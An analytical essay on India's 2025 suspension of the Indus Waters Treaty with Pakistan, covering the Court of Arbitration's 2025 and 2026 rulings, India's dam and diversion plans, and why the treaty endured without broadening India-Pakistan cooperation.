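India is adding storage in small amounts. Pakal Dul and Kiru, both in the Chenab basin, are close to completion and should help raise Jammu and Kashmir's generating capacity from 3,540 to more than 5,164 megawatts by December 2026, according to Business Standard. Ratle will follow, with its spillways due to reach full height in early 2027. Kiru and Ratle together would roughly double how long India could hold back the Chenab in normal operation, from 2.7 to 5.2 winter days, if their reservoirs have the pondage that India designed. Pakistan had disputed both figures before the court. The argument over pondage deserves to be taken seriously because a few million cubic metres at each plant add up when the plants stand one below another.

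None of this provides enough storage to carry summer water over into the winter. At the end of September, Vatsa (2026) judged in *India-Pakistan Water Row* that the abeyance had given India more freedom in running its plants, but that large storage or diversion was still years away. The New Indian Express editorial *Update Indus Waters Treaty for a changed era*, which supports the suspension, also cites the lack of big dams on these rivers, arguing in India's defence that without them it can hardly be starving Pakistan of water.

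Diversion would be a different kind of threat, because water held behind a dam must eventually reach Pakistan, while water moved into the Beas, one of the eastern rivers, is India's to use. India is moving ahead with a tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas, and Pakistan's foreign ministry has accused it of seeking to "weaponise water". A tunnel carrying 50 cubic metres a second all year would permanently remove about 5 per cent of the Chenab's annual flow and a quarter of the assumed winter flow. Pakistan has warned that it would treat diversion as an act of war, and an Indian minister said in mid-2026 that India was working to stop the flow into Pakistan. The tunnel is therefore the project most likely to test that warning, though not soon.

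The Pakistani politician Mohsin Leghari, in Pakistan Today's *Indus Waters Treaty Faces Renewed Strain in 2025* (2026), argued for better monitoring and more storage in Pakistan. The country's reservoirs hold less than 10 per cent of the water that rain and melting snow bring each year.

### India's reasons and Pakistan's answers

India's main justification for the suspension is terrorism. Its ambassador to the United Nations, P. Harish, has argued that normal cooperation is impossible with a state that uses cross-border terrorism as policy. Uttam Kumar Sinha, of a defence research institute in Delhi, told Business Standard that the attacks had destroyed the peaceful coexistence on which the treaty rested. Pakistan denies the charge and says that water and terrorism are separate questions. India itself made a similar argument in 1951, when Nehru insisted that the rivers had nothing to do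 with Kashmir. The ruling of August 2026 addresses whether an attack could legally justify suspension. The policy case depends on whether pressure on the rivers would change how Pakistan's government deals with militants, and after nineteen months India had won no concession.

Since before the attack, India has accused Pakistan of using the treaty's dispute procedure to delay plants that the treaty allows. The accusation has some basis, since Tulbul has stood unfinished since 1987 and Kishenganga took decades. But India finished both Baglihar and Kishenganga with fairly modest changes, and Pakistan took very few of India's many plants to an outside body. Part of the long delay after 2016 came from India's refusal to help set up the court. Pakistan replies that it has no quarrel with "lawful hydropower" and was using a procedure that India had agreed to.

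India argues that the treaty's limits on storage and flushing deprive Jammu and Kashmir of clean power. Salal's worn turbines support this, but the benefit of suspending the treaty is less clear. Officials told The Tribune that since the suspension Salal had reached its planned annual output of 3,082 million kilowatt-hours by 21 February. But it had produced about 3,490 million in 2014–15, when the treaty was in force and the sluices were plugged. Plants due to open in December 2026 were under construction long before April 2025, so India could build them under the treaty, though not always to the design it wanted.

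Population growth and climate change are the most reasonable grounds for revising the 1960 treaty but the least convincing for suspending it. Glaciers are melting faster, rainfall has become less regular, and both countries have many more people to feed. These pressures affect Pakistan at least as much as India, and warmer, less predictable rivers make exchanging data more valuable. A paper from the Centre for Peace Studies in New Delhi, which The Tribune summarized in October 2026, lists these pressures among India's reasons and recommends a modernized treaty with better water data and provisions for extreme weather. The two governments would have to meet to agree on these changes. Sinha fairly replies that Pakistan's shortages owe much to its own water management. Farming takes almost 90 per cent of the country's water, and many farmers still flood their fields.

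Pakistan's strongest counterargument concerns how India has acted. In Geo News' *India's hydro war on Pakistan* (2026), Senator Sherry Rehman counts "withheld data and unilateral declarations" as weapons alongside dams and diversions. The word "war" overstates what the flow measurements show. Still, an upstream state that stops explaining its operations will be blamed for floods it did not cause, as India was in July 2026.

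### The position in November 2026

Pakistan raised its case with the UN Security Council in letters in June and September 2026, but the Council took no collective action. At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya that November, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif accused India of using water as a weapon. Bhupender Yadav, India's environment minister, replied that river sharing could not rely on old rules or ignore the wider relations between neighbours. The New Indian Express expected India to also link water sharing to wider relations in its coming talks with Nepal and Bangladesh.

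On 20 November Randhir Jaiswal, the foreign ministry's spokesman, told reporters there was "absolutely no change" in India's position, according to Republic World's *‘Absolutely No Change’*. He was answering questions about Musadik Malik, Pakistan's climate minister, who had come to Delhi for a three-day cultural forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group to which both countries belong. Malik was the first Pakistani minister to visit India since May 2023. He avoided questions about his earlier warning that Pakistan would "cut off that hand" that reached for its water.

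The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported that on 22 November he said he would discuss the treaty if India invited Pakistan to bilateral talks. He was open to discussions based on evidence but stressed in The Express Tribune's *India urged to choose talks over provocation* (2026) that dialogue did not mean giving up Pakistan's positions. India had invited every member of the organisation to the forum but had not invited Pakistan to talks about the rivers.

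## The 2026 ruling that the treaty remains in force

Six days after the ceasefire of May 2025, the Court of Arbitration asked India and Pakistan how India's suspension of the treaty affected the case over Kishenganga and Ratle. The court existed only because of the treaty, so if the treaty had stopped operating, the case might have to stop too. Pakistan replied on 11 June, but India did not reply. The court answered the question on 27 June in its *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025).

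All five members of the court agreed that the suspension had no effect on the case. The treaty lets a court decide for itself whether it has the authority to hear a case. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and only another ratified treaty can end it. The court thought that compulsory arbitration could hardly work if either side could stop it partway through.

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, supported the same conclusion. A court's authority depends on the circumstances on the day the claimant files the case, which here was 19 August 2016. One precedent came from an earlier dispute between India and Pakistan. In 1971 India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace, and Pakistan complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. India argued that the council could not hear the complaint because the aviation treaties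 between the two countries were no longer operating. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1972, saying that if a mere claim of suspension were enough to remove jurisdiction, "means of defeating jurisdictional clauses would never be wanting".

The court applied the same rule to the case before Michel Lino, the neutral expert, although India had started that case. Even a claimant cannot always drop its own case, because the other side may want a binding decision. The court took no position on whether Lino had competence to hear the case in the first place.

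The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide what India meant by "abeyance" or whether India could justify it, and it did not rule on Pakistan's charge that India had broken the treaty's operating rules by emptying and refilling Baglihar that May. India's foreign ministry called the award a "charade at Pakistan's behest", according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*.

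### Reconstructing India's case

In 2026 the court took up the larger question of the treaty's status, on which Pakistan had asked it to rule. On 4 March Pakistan also applied for limits on construction at Ratle. The hearing lasted three days and ended on 28 April. India did not respond to the court's invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The court ruled on both requests on 31 August.

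India filed no pleadings, so the court put India's case together from official letters and public statements. The main document was a five-paragraph letter from India's water ministry, dated 24 April 2025. In it, the ministry cited population change and the need for clean energy, accused Pakistan of sustained terrorism, and said Pakistan had broken the treaty by refusing to negotiate changes. In May, India's foreign secretary added that Pakistan had always challenged Indian projects on the rivers. India's ambassador to the United Nations said Pakistan had violated the treaty's spirit.

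None of these statements cited a rule of international law allowing India to suspend the treaty, and India avoided the word "suspend". Pakistan called this "destructive ambiguity". The Government of Pakistan's *Submissions of Pakistan on Recent Developments* (2025) argued that India was using the Pahalgam attack to force a renegotiation it had wanted for years. India's letter gives that reading some support, since it opened with the requests for modification and raised terrorism only in its third paragraph.

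The court therefore tested every ground that might apply, including some that India had never clearly raised. This was more generous to India than ruling for Pakistan because India was absent. But the judges may not have found the strongest versions of the arguments India could have made, and nobody was there to challenge Pakistan's evidence.

### The treaty's text and sovereignty

"Abeyance" has no settled meaning in treaty law. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reported that the court therefore asked whether India had in effect tried to suspend or end the treaty, and whether it could do either alone. The treaty's text gave India no such right. Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, had also said in May 2025, just after meeting Modi, that the treaty had no provision for suspension and that any replacement would need both countries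 to agree.

India had also described the abeyance as a sovereign decision. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) quotes the court's reply that "there is no rule" letting a state leave a treaty on the basis of sovereignty. Under the principle of *pacta sunt servanda*, states must keep the agreements they make. This was probably the easiest ground to reject, because if sovereignty were enough, Pakistan could cancel India's right to the eastern rivers the same way.

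### Material breach

International law lets a state suspend a treaty on its own in a few situations, which are set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Neither India nor Pakistan has joined the convention, and the Indus treaty predates it by nine years, but many of the convention's articles reflect customary law. The Indus treaty lets a court apply customary law where necessary.

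Under Article 60 of the convention, one side may suspend a treaty if the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Pakistan had never repudiated the Indus treaty, so the court looked for an essential provision that Pakistan might have violated.

India's first complaint was that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate. The court found no clause that obliged either country to negotiate amendments, so a refusal could not be a breach. It also found letters in which Pakistan said it was willing to discuss possible changes. India might fairly answer that this willingness means little if the talks never begin, but that objection is diplomatic rather than legal.

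India also complained that Pakistan obstructed its dams by objecting to them. The court pointed out that the treaty gave neither country absolute rights and expressly allowed Pakistan to object. India had not accused Pakistan of abusing the procedure, and the court found no breach after reading the records of the Permanent Indus Commission.

### Terrorism and a treaty about water

The accusation of terrorism mattered most to India's public case. The court acknowledged that it was serious but did not decide whether it was true. It held that even if Pakistan had sponsored attacks, this would not be a material breach of the treaty, because the treaty regulates only what the two countries may do with the waters of the Indus system. If Pakistan supported the gunmen, it broke other rules of international law, and India would have to seek its remedy under those rules.

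India's letter also linked terrorism to water, saying that "security uncertainties" had directly impeded India's full use of its treaty rights. This argument was more promising because it alleged harm to something the treaty protects. But the court found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building hydropower plants on the western rivers, where it has built many and is building more. India would have had a stronger factual case if militants had attacked a dam site or driven off its engineers, although the legal objection might have defeated that case too.

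India's supporters define the treaty's purpose more broadly. In July, some weeks before the award, the Embassy of India in Thimphu (2026) published an article that questioned whether a treaty can continue when one side has defeated its purpose. The argument relies on the treaty's preamble, which mentions goodwill and friendship. If friendship is the purpose, sponsoring attacks surely defeats it.

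Pakistan had answered in 2025 that a state cannot commit a material breach by violating a preamble. That seems right, because the preamble describes the spirit in which the two governments signed and requires nothing of them. If violating that spirit were a material breach, either country could have suspended the treaty during any of their wars, and in many of the years between them. Pakistan's reading is still uncomfortable for India, which must keep its promises about water to a government that it believes is helping to kill its citizens, and may not use the treaty to make that government stop.

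### Changed circumstances

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Pakistan called the threshold for suspending a treaty "punishingly high", and courts rarely accept this ground.

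India's statements listed population growth, rising demand for energy, better dam technology, worsening terrorism and climate change. The court held that none met all the conditions. Some were foreseeable in 1960, some were not central to the two countries' consent, and some did not radically alter India's obligations.

Population and energy are the easy cases, because the negotiators of the 1950s argued for years about each country's future needs. Climate change is harder, since nobody in 1960 planned for the loss of glaciers. But India's main duty is to let the western rivers flow, not to deliver a fixed volume to Pakistan, so a drier river does not make that duty more burdensome. Better technology has made the limits on Indian dams more frustrating but has not changed them.

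Pakistan also argued in 2025 that the treaty resembled a boundary treaty, a kind that Article 62 exempts, and that India had waited too long to raise changes that had been under way for decades. The comparison with a boundary is weak for the rules on pondage but fits the division of the rivers quite well, since both countries have built around that division for more than sixty years.

### Armed conflict

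India suspended the treaty two weeks before the fighting of May 2025, so war cannot have been its original reason. The court still considered whether armed conflict could justify the suspension. It found that no international armed conflict existed between the two countries at the time of the award, nearly sixteen months after the ceasefire. That finding would have settled the question, but the court also held that a treaty of this type would stay in operation during such a conflict.

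The second holding is much broader, because it would cover a future war. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, has listed kinds of treaty that it presumes will continue during a war. Pakistan relied on three of them: treaties that create permanent rights, treaties about international rivers and the works on them, and treaties for settling disputes peacefully. The Indus treaty fits all three. The presumption also makes practical sense, because farmers need water during a war, and a procedure for settling disputes is of little use if it lapses when relations are at their worst.

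The court also noted that the treaty had remained in force through several armed conflicts since 1960. India's restraint in 1965 contributed to this by helping to show that the treaty could operate in wartime.

The holding concerns legal duties but cannot guarantee that either army would respect them. India and Pakistan may also still be able to dispute particular duties. For example, shelling near a dam on the front line would excuse postponing a commissioner's tour of it, but would not excuse ending the treaty.

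### Countermeasures

Unlike the grounds above, a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. A state temporarily stops performing a duty to make another state end a wrong, which does not have to be a breach of the same treaty. This could have been India's best argument, because it would have avoided the objection that terrorism has nothing to do with water. India's announcement also had roughly the right form, since India promised to resume its duties once Pakistan stopped supporting militants.

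The conditions are strict, however. The other state must actually have committed a wrong, and the response must be proportionate and aim to secure compliance, not to punish. The state responding should be able to reverse the measure and remains bound by any procedure for settling disputes with the other side. Pakistan said that India met none of these conditions. In a letter of 8 May 2025, Pakistan had offered to agree to the urgent appointment of a Court of Arbitration if India wanted to pursue claims that Pakistan had broken the treaty. It had received no answer by 11 June.

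The court held that India had not met the conditions. It found that the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent India from resuming performance of the treaty, and disable the procedure for settling disputes. The last reason is the most convincing, because India had suspended the whole treaty, including the means of testing whether the suspension was lawful. The point about resuming performance is strong for permanent works such as dams and tunnels, but weaker for river data, which India could start sending again at any time. If India had withheld only the data and said exactly what Pakistan had to do, the case would have been harder to decide, although India would still have had to prove that Pakistan was responsible for the attack.

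### The order on Ratle

In a separate order on the Ratle plant, the court had to decide whether Pakistan's objections were at least arguable and whether Pakistan needed protection before Lino ruled on the design. It found the objections to the spillway, intake, freeboard and pondage plausible, and it accepted Pakistan's warning that Lino's decision would come too late to undo the concrete work.

The court granted three of Pakistan's five requests, with changes. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) describes the two the court refused.

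| Pakistan's request | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Limit work on the dam wall | India may not pour concrete above a set level | Until 90 days after Lino's final decision |
| Limit work on the power intake | India may not pour concrete above a set level | Until 90 days after Lino's final decision |
| Notice of changes to the construction schedule | India must inform the court, Lino and Pakistan | Until Lino's final decision |
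| A statement that India is building at its own risk | Refused | |
| An order to return to full compliance until the court ruled on the treaty's status | Refused | |

The court called the refused measures unnecessary. The last one plainly was, since the court ruled on the treaty's status the same day.

If Lino decides in July 2027, the limits on concrete will last until about October. Obeying the order would therefore put the low spillway eight or nine months behind India's schedule.

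It is unusual for one body to restrict construction to protect another's decision, particularly when Lino had already refused to impose similar limits. The court held that it had the power to protect his proceedings. The Permanent Court of Arbitration recorded that India had told Lino, in letters between December 2024 and February 2025, that the treaty gave him no power to order interim measures. If India was right, only a court could have protected Pakistan's position at Ratle, but India does not accept that this court lawfully exists.

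### India's rejection

India's foreign ministry rejected the award the day it came out. The ministry said the World Bank had set up the court "in patent breach" of the treaty, that the court could not rule on India's sovereign decisions, and that the abeyance remained in force. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the ruling vindicated his country's position.

India objected to how the court was formed before it put the treaty in abeyance, and that objection could only invalidate the award. It would not give India a reason to suspend the treaty, whose text the court did not change. India has not published a legal argument for the suspension as detailed as its argument against the court.

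Some reports of the ruling contain errors that affect how binding it looks. ThePrint wrote that awards bind only when both countries accept the panel, a condition that is not in the treaty. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* said that the neutral expert's process had been discontinued after India put the treaty in abeyance, but Lino, the neutral expert, has continued without India.

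Legal commentators divide partly by country. *Supplemental Award in Indus Waters Case* (2025), from the Pakistani research institute IPRI, argues that states could escape any binding procedure if they could end a court's jurisdiction after a case had begun. Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* similarly argues that a government can reject a tribunal politically without making it "disappear legally". Pratap (2026), who is more concerned with what happens next, thinks India is determined to modify the treaty, which the treaty allows but politics makes difficult. He also thinks the two countries will have to cooperate if they want to update it. The award does not make an update more likely, because it confirms that Pakistan has no duty to negotiate amendments.

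There is no sign that India has complied. Its foreign ministry said that the court's pronouncements, "now or in the future", would have no effect on Indian projects (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). The court cannot enforce its order and may struggle to find out whether India is obeying it. Lino had told India to send him an updated construction schedule by 25 April 2025, two days after the suspension, but he had not received one by January 2026.

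## Why the treaty lasted and why cooperation did not spread

In 1965 India could have withheld water that Pakistan's canals still drew from the eastern rivers, but by its own account it did so only where Pakistan had placed no order. After gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008, India broke off political talks but left the Indus treaty alone. That attack killed more than six times as many people as the one at Pahalgam in April 2025, so the size of the provocation cannot explain why India suspended the treaty when it did. By then, India's reasons for staying in the treaty must have weakened, or its complaints must have grown.

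### Reasons to stay

The table compares five common explanations of the treaty's durability with the main episodes. It covers only India's reasons because Pakistan, as the downstream state, had no better way to protect its water than the treaty.

| Reason for India to stay | 1965 | 1971 to 2008 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty required little contact | Weak, since India still had to deliver water | Strong while India built few large plants | Weaker, since new plants raised new questions |
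| India could not store the western rivers | True, but it could have withheld the eastern ones | Strong | Slightly weaker |
| Leaving would cost it money and loans | Strong | Weak once the payments had ended | Very weak |
| The commission settled small problems | It probably did not meet for some months | Strong in most years | No meeting since May 2022 |
| Others might retaliate | Strong, since India did not yet have all the eastern rivers | Moderate | Weaker over water, though Pakistan could threaten war |

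Since 1970 India has been able to meet its main duty to Pakistan by leaving the western rivers alone. Article III of the treaty obliges it to "let flow" their waters, which requires no meeting or joint decision. The war of 1965 offers a small test of whether this matters, because some of India's duties then depended on action by Pakistan and others did not. India paid the World Bank its fixed instalment on time, but the supply to the Central Bari Doab Channels, which needed an order from Pakistan, failed. Similarly, in the recent breakdown the commission's work has stopped but the western rivers still reach Pakistan.

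Hydropower gradually weakened this protection, because the two countries had more to agree on as India built more plants. Under Article VII, each country must notify the other of any works it thinks would materially affect the other, and the design rules give Pakistan grounds to question every large plant.

India's lack of storage is a good explanation for why it did not stop the western rivers, but a poor one for why it stayed in the treaty. India's Ministry of Water Resources, in an undated note with figures up to 2011–12, said that India had built none of the storage the treaty allows. With nowhere to keep the water, India would have gained little of it by leaving. Yet in 1965 India mostly held back when it could have shut off some of Pakistan's canals, and in 2025 it suspended the treaty even though it could still interrupt the Chenab for only two or three days in winter.

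The shortage of storage may even have made the suspension easier. Naho Mirumachi, who studies shared rivers at King's College London, thinks stopping the flow would take great effort and expense over a long time, and she considers the treaty's demise symbolic in the short term (King's Global Affairs, 2026, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*). If she is right, India could announce the abeyance knowing that nearly all the water would still reach Pakistan.

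Money explains the signing and the first ten years. The agreement that set up the Indus Basin Development Fund, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, records that the promised aid had "influenced" Pakistan in concluding the treaty. India wanted loans from the World Bank. But India's last instalment to the fund fell due in 1969, and the treaty operated for more than fifty years afterward.

The Bank's part in the treaty was also smaller than its reputation suggests. It signed only for the purposes of Articles V and X and Annexures F, G and H. Article V (India's payments), Article X (hostilities before April 1965) and Annexure H (the transition) had all ceased to apply by 1970. That left the Bank with a role only under Annexures F and G, which cover the neutral expert and the Court of Arbitration. India's quarrel with the Bank since 2022 has been about how it carried out that role.

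The commission's contribution is harder to judge. It settled questions about several plants without involving ministers, but it could not settle the disputes over Salal, Tulbul, Baglihar and Kishenganga. It also seems to have gone months without meeting around the wars, yet the treaty lasted. Some statistical evidence suggests that such bodies matter. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied river treaties formed since 1950 and found that water scarcity raises the risk of conflict, but that highly institutionalized treaties are effective at helping states avoid it. Such treaties provide for monitoring, settling conflicts, enforcement and delegating authority to international organizations. States that expect to get along may write stronger treaties in the first place, which would exaggerate the effect, but that objection hardly applies to India and Pakistan. Their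 treaty has strong provisions for monitoring and settling disputes, but nobody can enforce it, and by 2025 the monitoring had stopped.

Fear of retaliation was most powerful while India was waiting for the eastern rivers. In 1965 its government worried that a default would let Pakistan reopen the division of the rivers. Since 1970 India has had the eastern rivers to itself, and Pakistan, which is downstream, cannot take them back. India also has reason to worry about China, which is upstream on the Brahmaputra and could cite India's conduct on the Indus to justify its own. This worry could plausibly restrain India, though it is difficult to show that it ever decided what India did. According to King's Global Affairs, China stopped sharing data about its huge new dam on the Brahmaputra in June 2023, almost two years before India suspended the Indus treaty, so India's good conduct on the Indus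 had not protected it there.

The biggest change was probably in how much India valued the treaty. At the time of the Mumbai attack, India had recently won most of the Baglihar case and the commission was still resolving questions about other plants. By 2025 it had lost the argument over flushing, faced two sets of proceedings over the same dams, and twice asked for changes without getting them. Its politics had changed too, and the threats now came from ministers rather than the opposition. The attack at Pahalgam gave India an occasion to suspend a treaty it already wanted to rewrite.

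### Keeping water apart from everything else

Lilienthal had hoped for spillover, but India and Pakistan got something closer to encapsulation, in which cooperation continues in its own field without spreading to others. The treaty's text encouraged this. Under Article XI, the treaty governs the two countries' rights and obligations "with respect only to the use of the waters of the Rivers" and related matters. Neither country recognizes or gives up any other claim by signing the treaty or carrying it out, and neither may invoke it to support or dispute such a claim. The article also bars using the treaty as a precedent or as the source of any general principle of law.

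The Mangla Dam shows why both governments wanted these clauses. It stands in the part of Kashmir that Pakistan administers and India claims, yet India paid into the fund that helped build it. Without some protection, Pakistan could have presented the payment as Indian acceptance of Pakistani control of the land. Under Article V, the payment also gave India no say in Pakistan's works and did not amount to agreement with them. Pakistan needed the same protection when it examined designs for Indian dams in territory Pakistan claims.

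Article XI is a weaker explanation of why cooperation did not spread, because it would not have been much of an obstacle if the two governments had wanted to build on the treaty. It stopped them from citing the treaty in an argument over Kashmir, but they could still have come to trust each other more because the treaty worked, and opened talks on Kashmir on the basis of that trust.

Article VII, headed "Future Co-operation", allowed for this. In it, India and Pakistan recognized a common interest in developing the rivers and declared that they would cooperate "to the fullest possible extent". The article gives observation stations, drainage works and joint engineering works as examples. Either country may provide the first two for the other, at the other's expense, if it considers them practicable. Joint engineering works, the last remnant of Lilienthal's plan, need the agreement of both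 governments. The article lists no specific projects and sets no budget or deadline.

The commission could not easily widen cooperation. Under Article VIII, it studies a development problem when both governments refer the problem to it. If only one does, the other country's commissioner needs his own government's permission to act. Either government could therefore stop a joint scheme before anyone had studied it, and the two countries never built one. Jayaram (2020), in *India–Pakistan River Water Sharing*, finds little progress in turning the functional division of the waters into "effective" cooperation.

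Very few people took part in what cooperation there was. The treaty lets each commissioner bring two advisers on an inspection, so the official party numbers at most six. The Indian ministry's note records 117 tours since 1960, which makes at most about 700 places in half a century, and the same engineers must have filled many of them. Farmers, members of parliament and universities had no part in this work, and the commissioners reported only to their own governments. However well the engineers got on, they had no obvious way to change how two large countries regarded each other. But a small group could work quietly, and wider participation might well have brought in the quarrels that Eugene Black had tried to keep out.

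### Jammu and Kashmir

The people of Kashmir, who were at the centre of the conflict, had no say in the treaty and suffered some of its worst effects. India's stretches of the western rivers lie mostly in what was then the state of Jammu and Kashmir, so the treaty's limits on Indian irrigation, storage and hydropower fell largely there. The benefits went to farmers on the plains of Indian Punjab, Rajasthan and Pakistan. On the Pakistani side, the Mangla reservoir flooded the old town of Mirpur and displaced roughly 100,000 people. The state legislature in Indian-administered Kashmir called for a review of the treaty in the early 2000s. When India suspended the treaty in 2025, Omar Abdullah, the chief minister, called the agreement deeply unfair to his people.

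Tahira and Enamul argue in *Scale interactions in transboundary water governance of Indus river* that treating a river as a matter between national governments marginalizes other interests. In Kashmir, this meant that people had little reason to see the treaty as a model for settling anything else, because many saw it as one more decision that others had made about them.

Some of the grievance should be directed at their own governments. According to the ministry's note, the treaty allows India to irrigate 701,000 more acres from the western rivers than it did in 1960, but only 270,000 of these before it builds storage and releases water from it. By 2011–12 India had added about 142,000 acres, little more than half of what it could have added without storage. The complaint about hydropower limits is stronger, because India did want to build more hydropower than the treaty allowed.

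A better role for Jammu and Kashmir would not have removed the main obstacle to wider cooperation, the dispute over who owned Kashmir. The negotiators of the 1950s could settle the water dispute because Pakistan's farmers did not need their water to come from the Sutlej in particular. With enough money, engineers could replace one source with another and build dams to increase the usable supply. But both countries claimed Kashmir, and no one could have given the loser an equivalent valley elsewhere. Sovereignty over Kashmir also mattered to each government's idea of what kind of state it was, so more data or better engineering would not have narrowed the disagreement.

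### Talks and trade

If the treaty had improved wider relations, the effect should have appeared soon after 1960, while Nehru and Ayub Khan were both still in office. They had a serious opportunity to negotiate in December 1962, when India had just lost a border war to China and wanted Western arms. The United States and Britain pressed India to talk to Pakistan about Kashmir. Swaran Singh for India and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto for Pakistan held six rounds of talks, which ended without agreement in May 1963. India offered to adjust the ceasefire line in Pakistan's favour, but Pakistan wanted nearly the whole state and would have left India a small area in the south.

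India's defeat and Western pressure explain why the two sides negotiated, so the treaty does not seem to have prompted the talks. It also did not make the bargaining easier. By the usual account, Pakistan argued that control of the rivers should be a factor in drawing a new boundary. If so, Pakistan still saw the rivers as a reason to want the territory two and a half years after signing a treaty that guaranteed it the water. It was apparently unwilling to rely on that guarantee alone.

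The composite dialogue was a longer attempt, in which the two governments agreed in 1997 to discuss eight subjects in parallel, including Kashmir, terrorism, trade and the Tulbul project on the Jhelum. The talks began in 1998, stopped after Kargil, and resumed in 2004. Water was on the agenda as a problem to solve, because the commission had failed to settle Tulbul, and the dialogue did not settle it either. In these years envoys of Pervez Musharraf and Manmohan Singh also worked privately on a plan for Kashmir, and they probably came closer to a settlement than anyone before them. A ceasefire in Kashmir from late 2003 helped them, but the effort faded as Musharraf lost power at home. The water treaty does not appear to have contributed to this progress.

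The separation kept goodwill over water from spreading, but it had one benefit in this period, because it also contained a dispute over water. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert on Baglihar in January 2005, in the middle of the dialogue, and the talks carried on.

Trade was much more fragile than the treaty. The 1965 war stopped most trade between the two countries for about nine years. India gave Pakistan normal trading status in 1996 and withdrew it in February 2019, after the attack at Pulwama. Pakistan halted trade that August, when India ended Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status. Trade was still suspended at the start of 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026).

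Cooperation had not spread and created other links, which may have left the treaty more exposed. A government that wants to punish a neighbour without fighting usually starts by restricting trade and visas or suspending official talks. India had already taken most of these steps by 2025, and the treaty was one of the few substantial links left to cut.

### The agreement on nuclear installations

India did not suspend another narrow agreement with Pakistan, which prohibits each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations and requires the two to exchange lists of them every 1 January. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed it on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. Indian Defense News traces it to Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a large Indian military exercise in 1986, which made Pakistan fear an attack on its own nuclear sites.

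India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations as usual on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they had bombed each other's territory. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes officials handing over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th consecutive exchange. The exchanges had also continued through the Kargil war, the standoff of 2001–02 and the crises of 2016 and 2019.

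There are several likely reasons why the nuclear agreement outlasted the water treaty. Each country has reactors that the other could attack, so each depends on the other's restraint, whereas India can affect Pakistan's river supply far more than Pakistan can affect India's. The nuclear agreement also requires only one exchange a year, through ordinary diplomats. It involves no designs to argue over and no outside court, and no Indian region loses electricity because of it, so India would gain almost nothing by leaving.

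The nuclear agreement is even narrower than the water treaty and has done no more to settle Kashmir, but it led to some cooperation on related matters. India and Pakistan later agreed to notify each other of military exercises and missile tests. This is evidence against the view that the water treaty failed because it was too narrow. Unlike the water treaty, the nuclear agreement does not regularly give the two countries new things to disagree about.

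The fighting of May 2025 tested the agreement more severely than handing over lists does. Reports at the time claimed that India had struck a nuclear facility at Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, denied that India had targeted it. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he said that a munition sent to look for radars might have come down there after failing to find one. His account is consistent with the agreement, but it comes from one side. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the site was on them.

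The two countries also exchanged lists of prisoners that day. The procedure was working, but Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) reports that 167 fishermen and other civilians were still in prison after completing their sentences, and that India asked Pakistan to speed up their release.

### Statistical studies of water and peace

India and Pakistan are only one case of water cooperation. Ide and Detges (2018), in *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking*, examined pairs of states from 1956 to 2006 and found that more water cooperation made an improvement in a pair's wider relations more likely in any given year. They measured cooperation by counting friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years, such as scientific exchanges, economic help or statements of support. An improvement meant moving up a five-step scale that runs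 from severe rivalry through lesser rivalry, negative peace (an absence of fighting) and warm peace to a security community.

The result is weakest for countries like India and Pakistan. Ide explains in *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics* that the study covered states sharing a river basin, and that the correlation among pairs in intense conflict was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Detges and Ide (2019) go further in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, saying that the effect does not apply to states with tense relations. The first wording is safer, because a result can miss significance simply for lack of cases. Either way, the study gives little reason to expect that water cooperation would have moved India and Pakistan towards peace.

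Water is one of the easier subjects to cooperate on, so governments that already want better relations may start there. Detges and Ide suspect that water cooperation is partly a sign of improving relations and partly a cause. Ide also notes that other changes seemed to matter more, including shifts in the international system, such as the end of the Cold War, and the establishment of democracy in both countries.

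In a companion study, *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, Ide (2018) examined whether signing a cooperative agreement on rivers or protected areas helped rival states to reconcile. The statistical part used 3,164 observations from 1946 to 2010, each covering one pair of states in one year. Because the same pairs appear year after year, there are far fewer independent cases than observations. Ide also compared 20 cases to see which combinations of conditions went with reconciliation, and studied six in more detail.

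He found that an agreement made reconciliation significantly more likely in the next five years, but only where the rivals had already begun to reconcile. It also helped if both states were politically stable, paid attention to environmental problems and had cooperated on them before. India and Pakistan in 1960 had no real reconciliation under way and little history of cooperation on the rivers. They went to war just under five years after signing.

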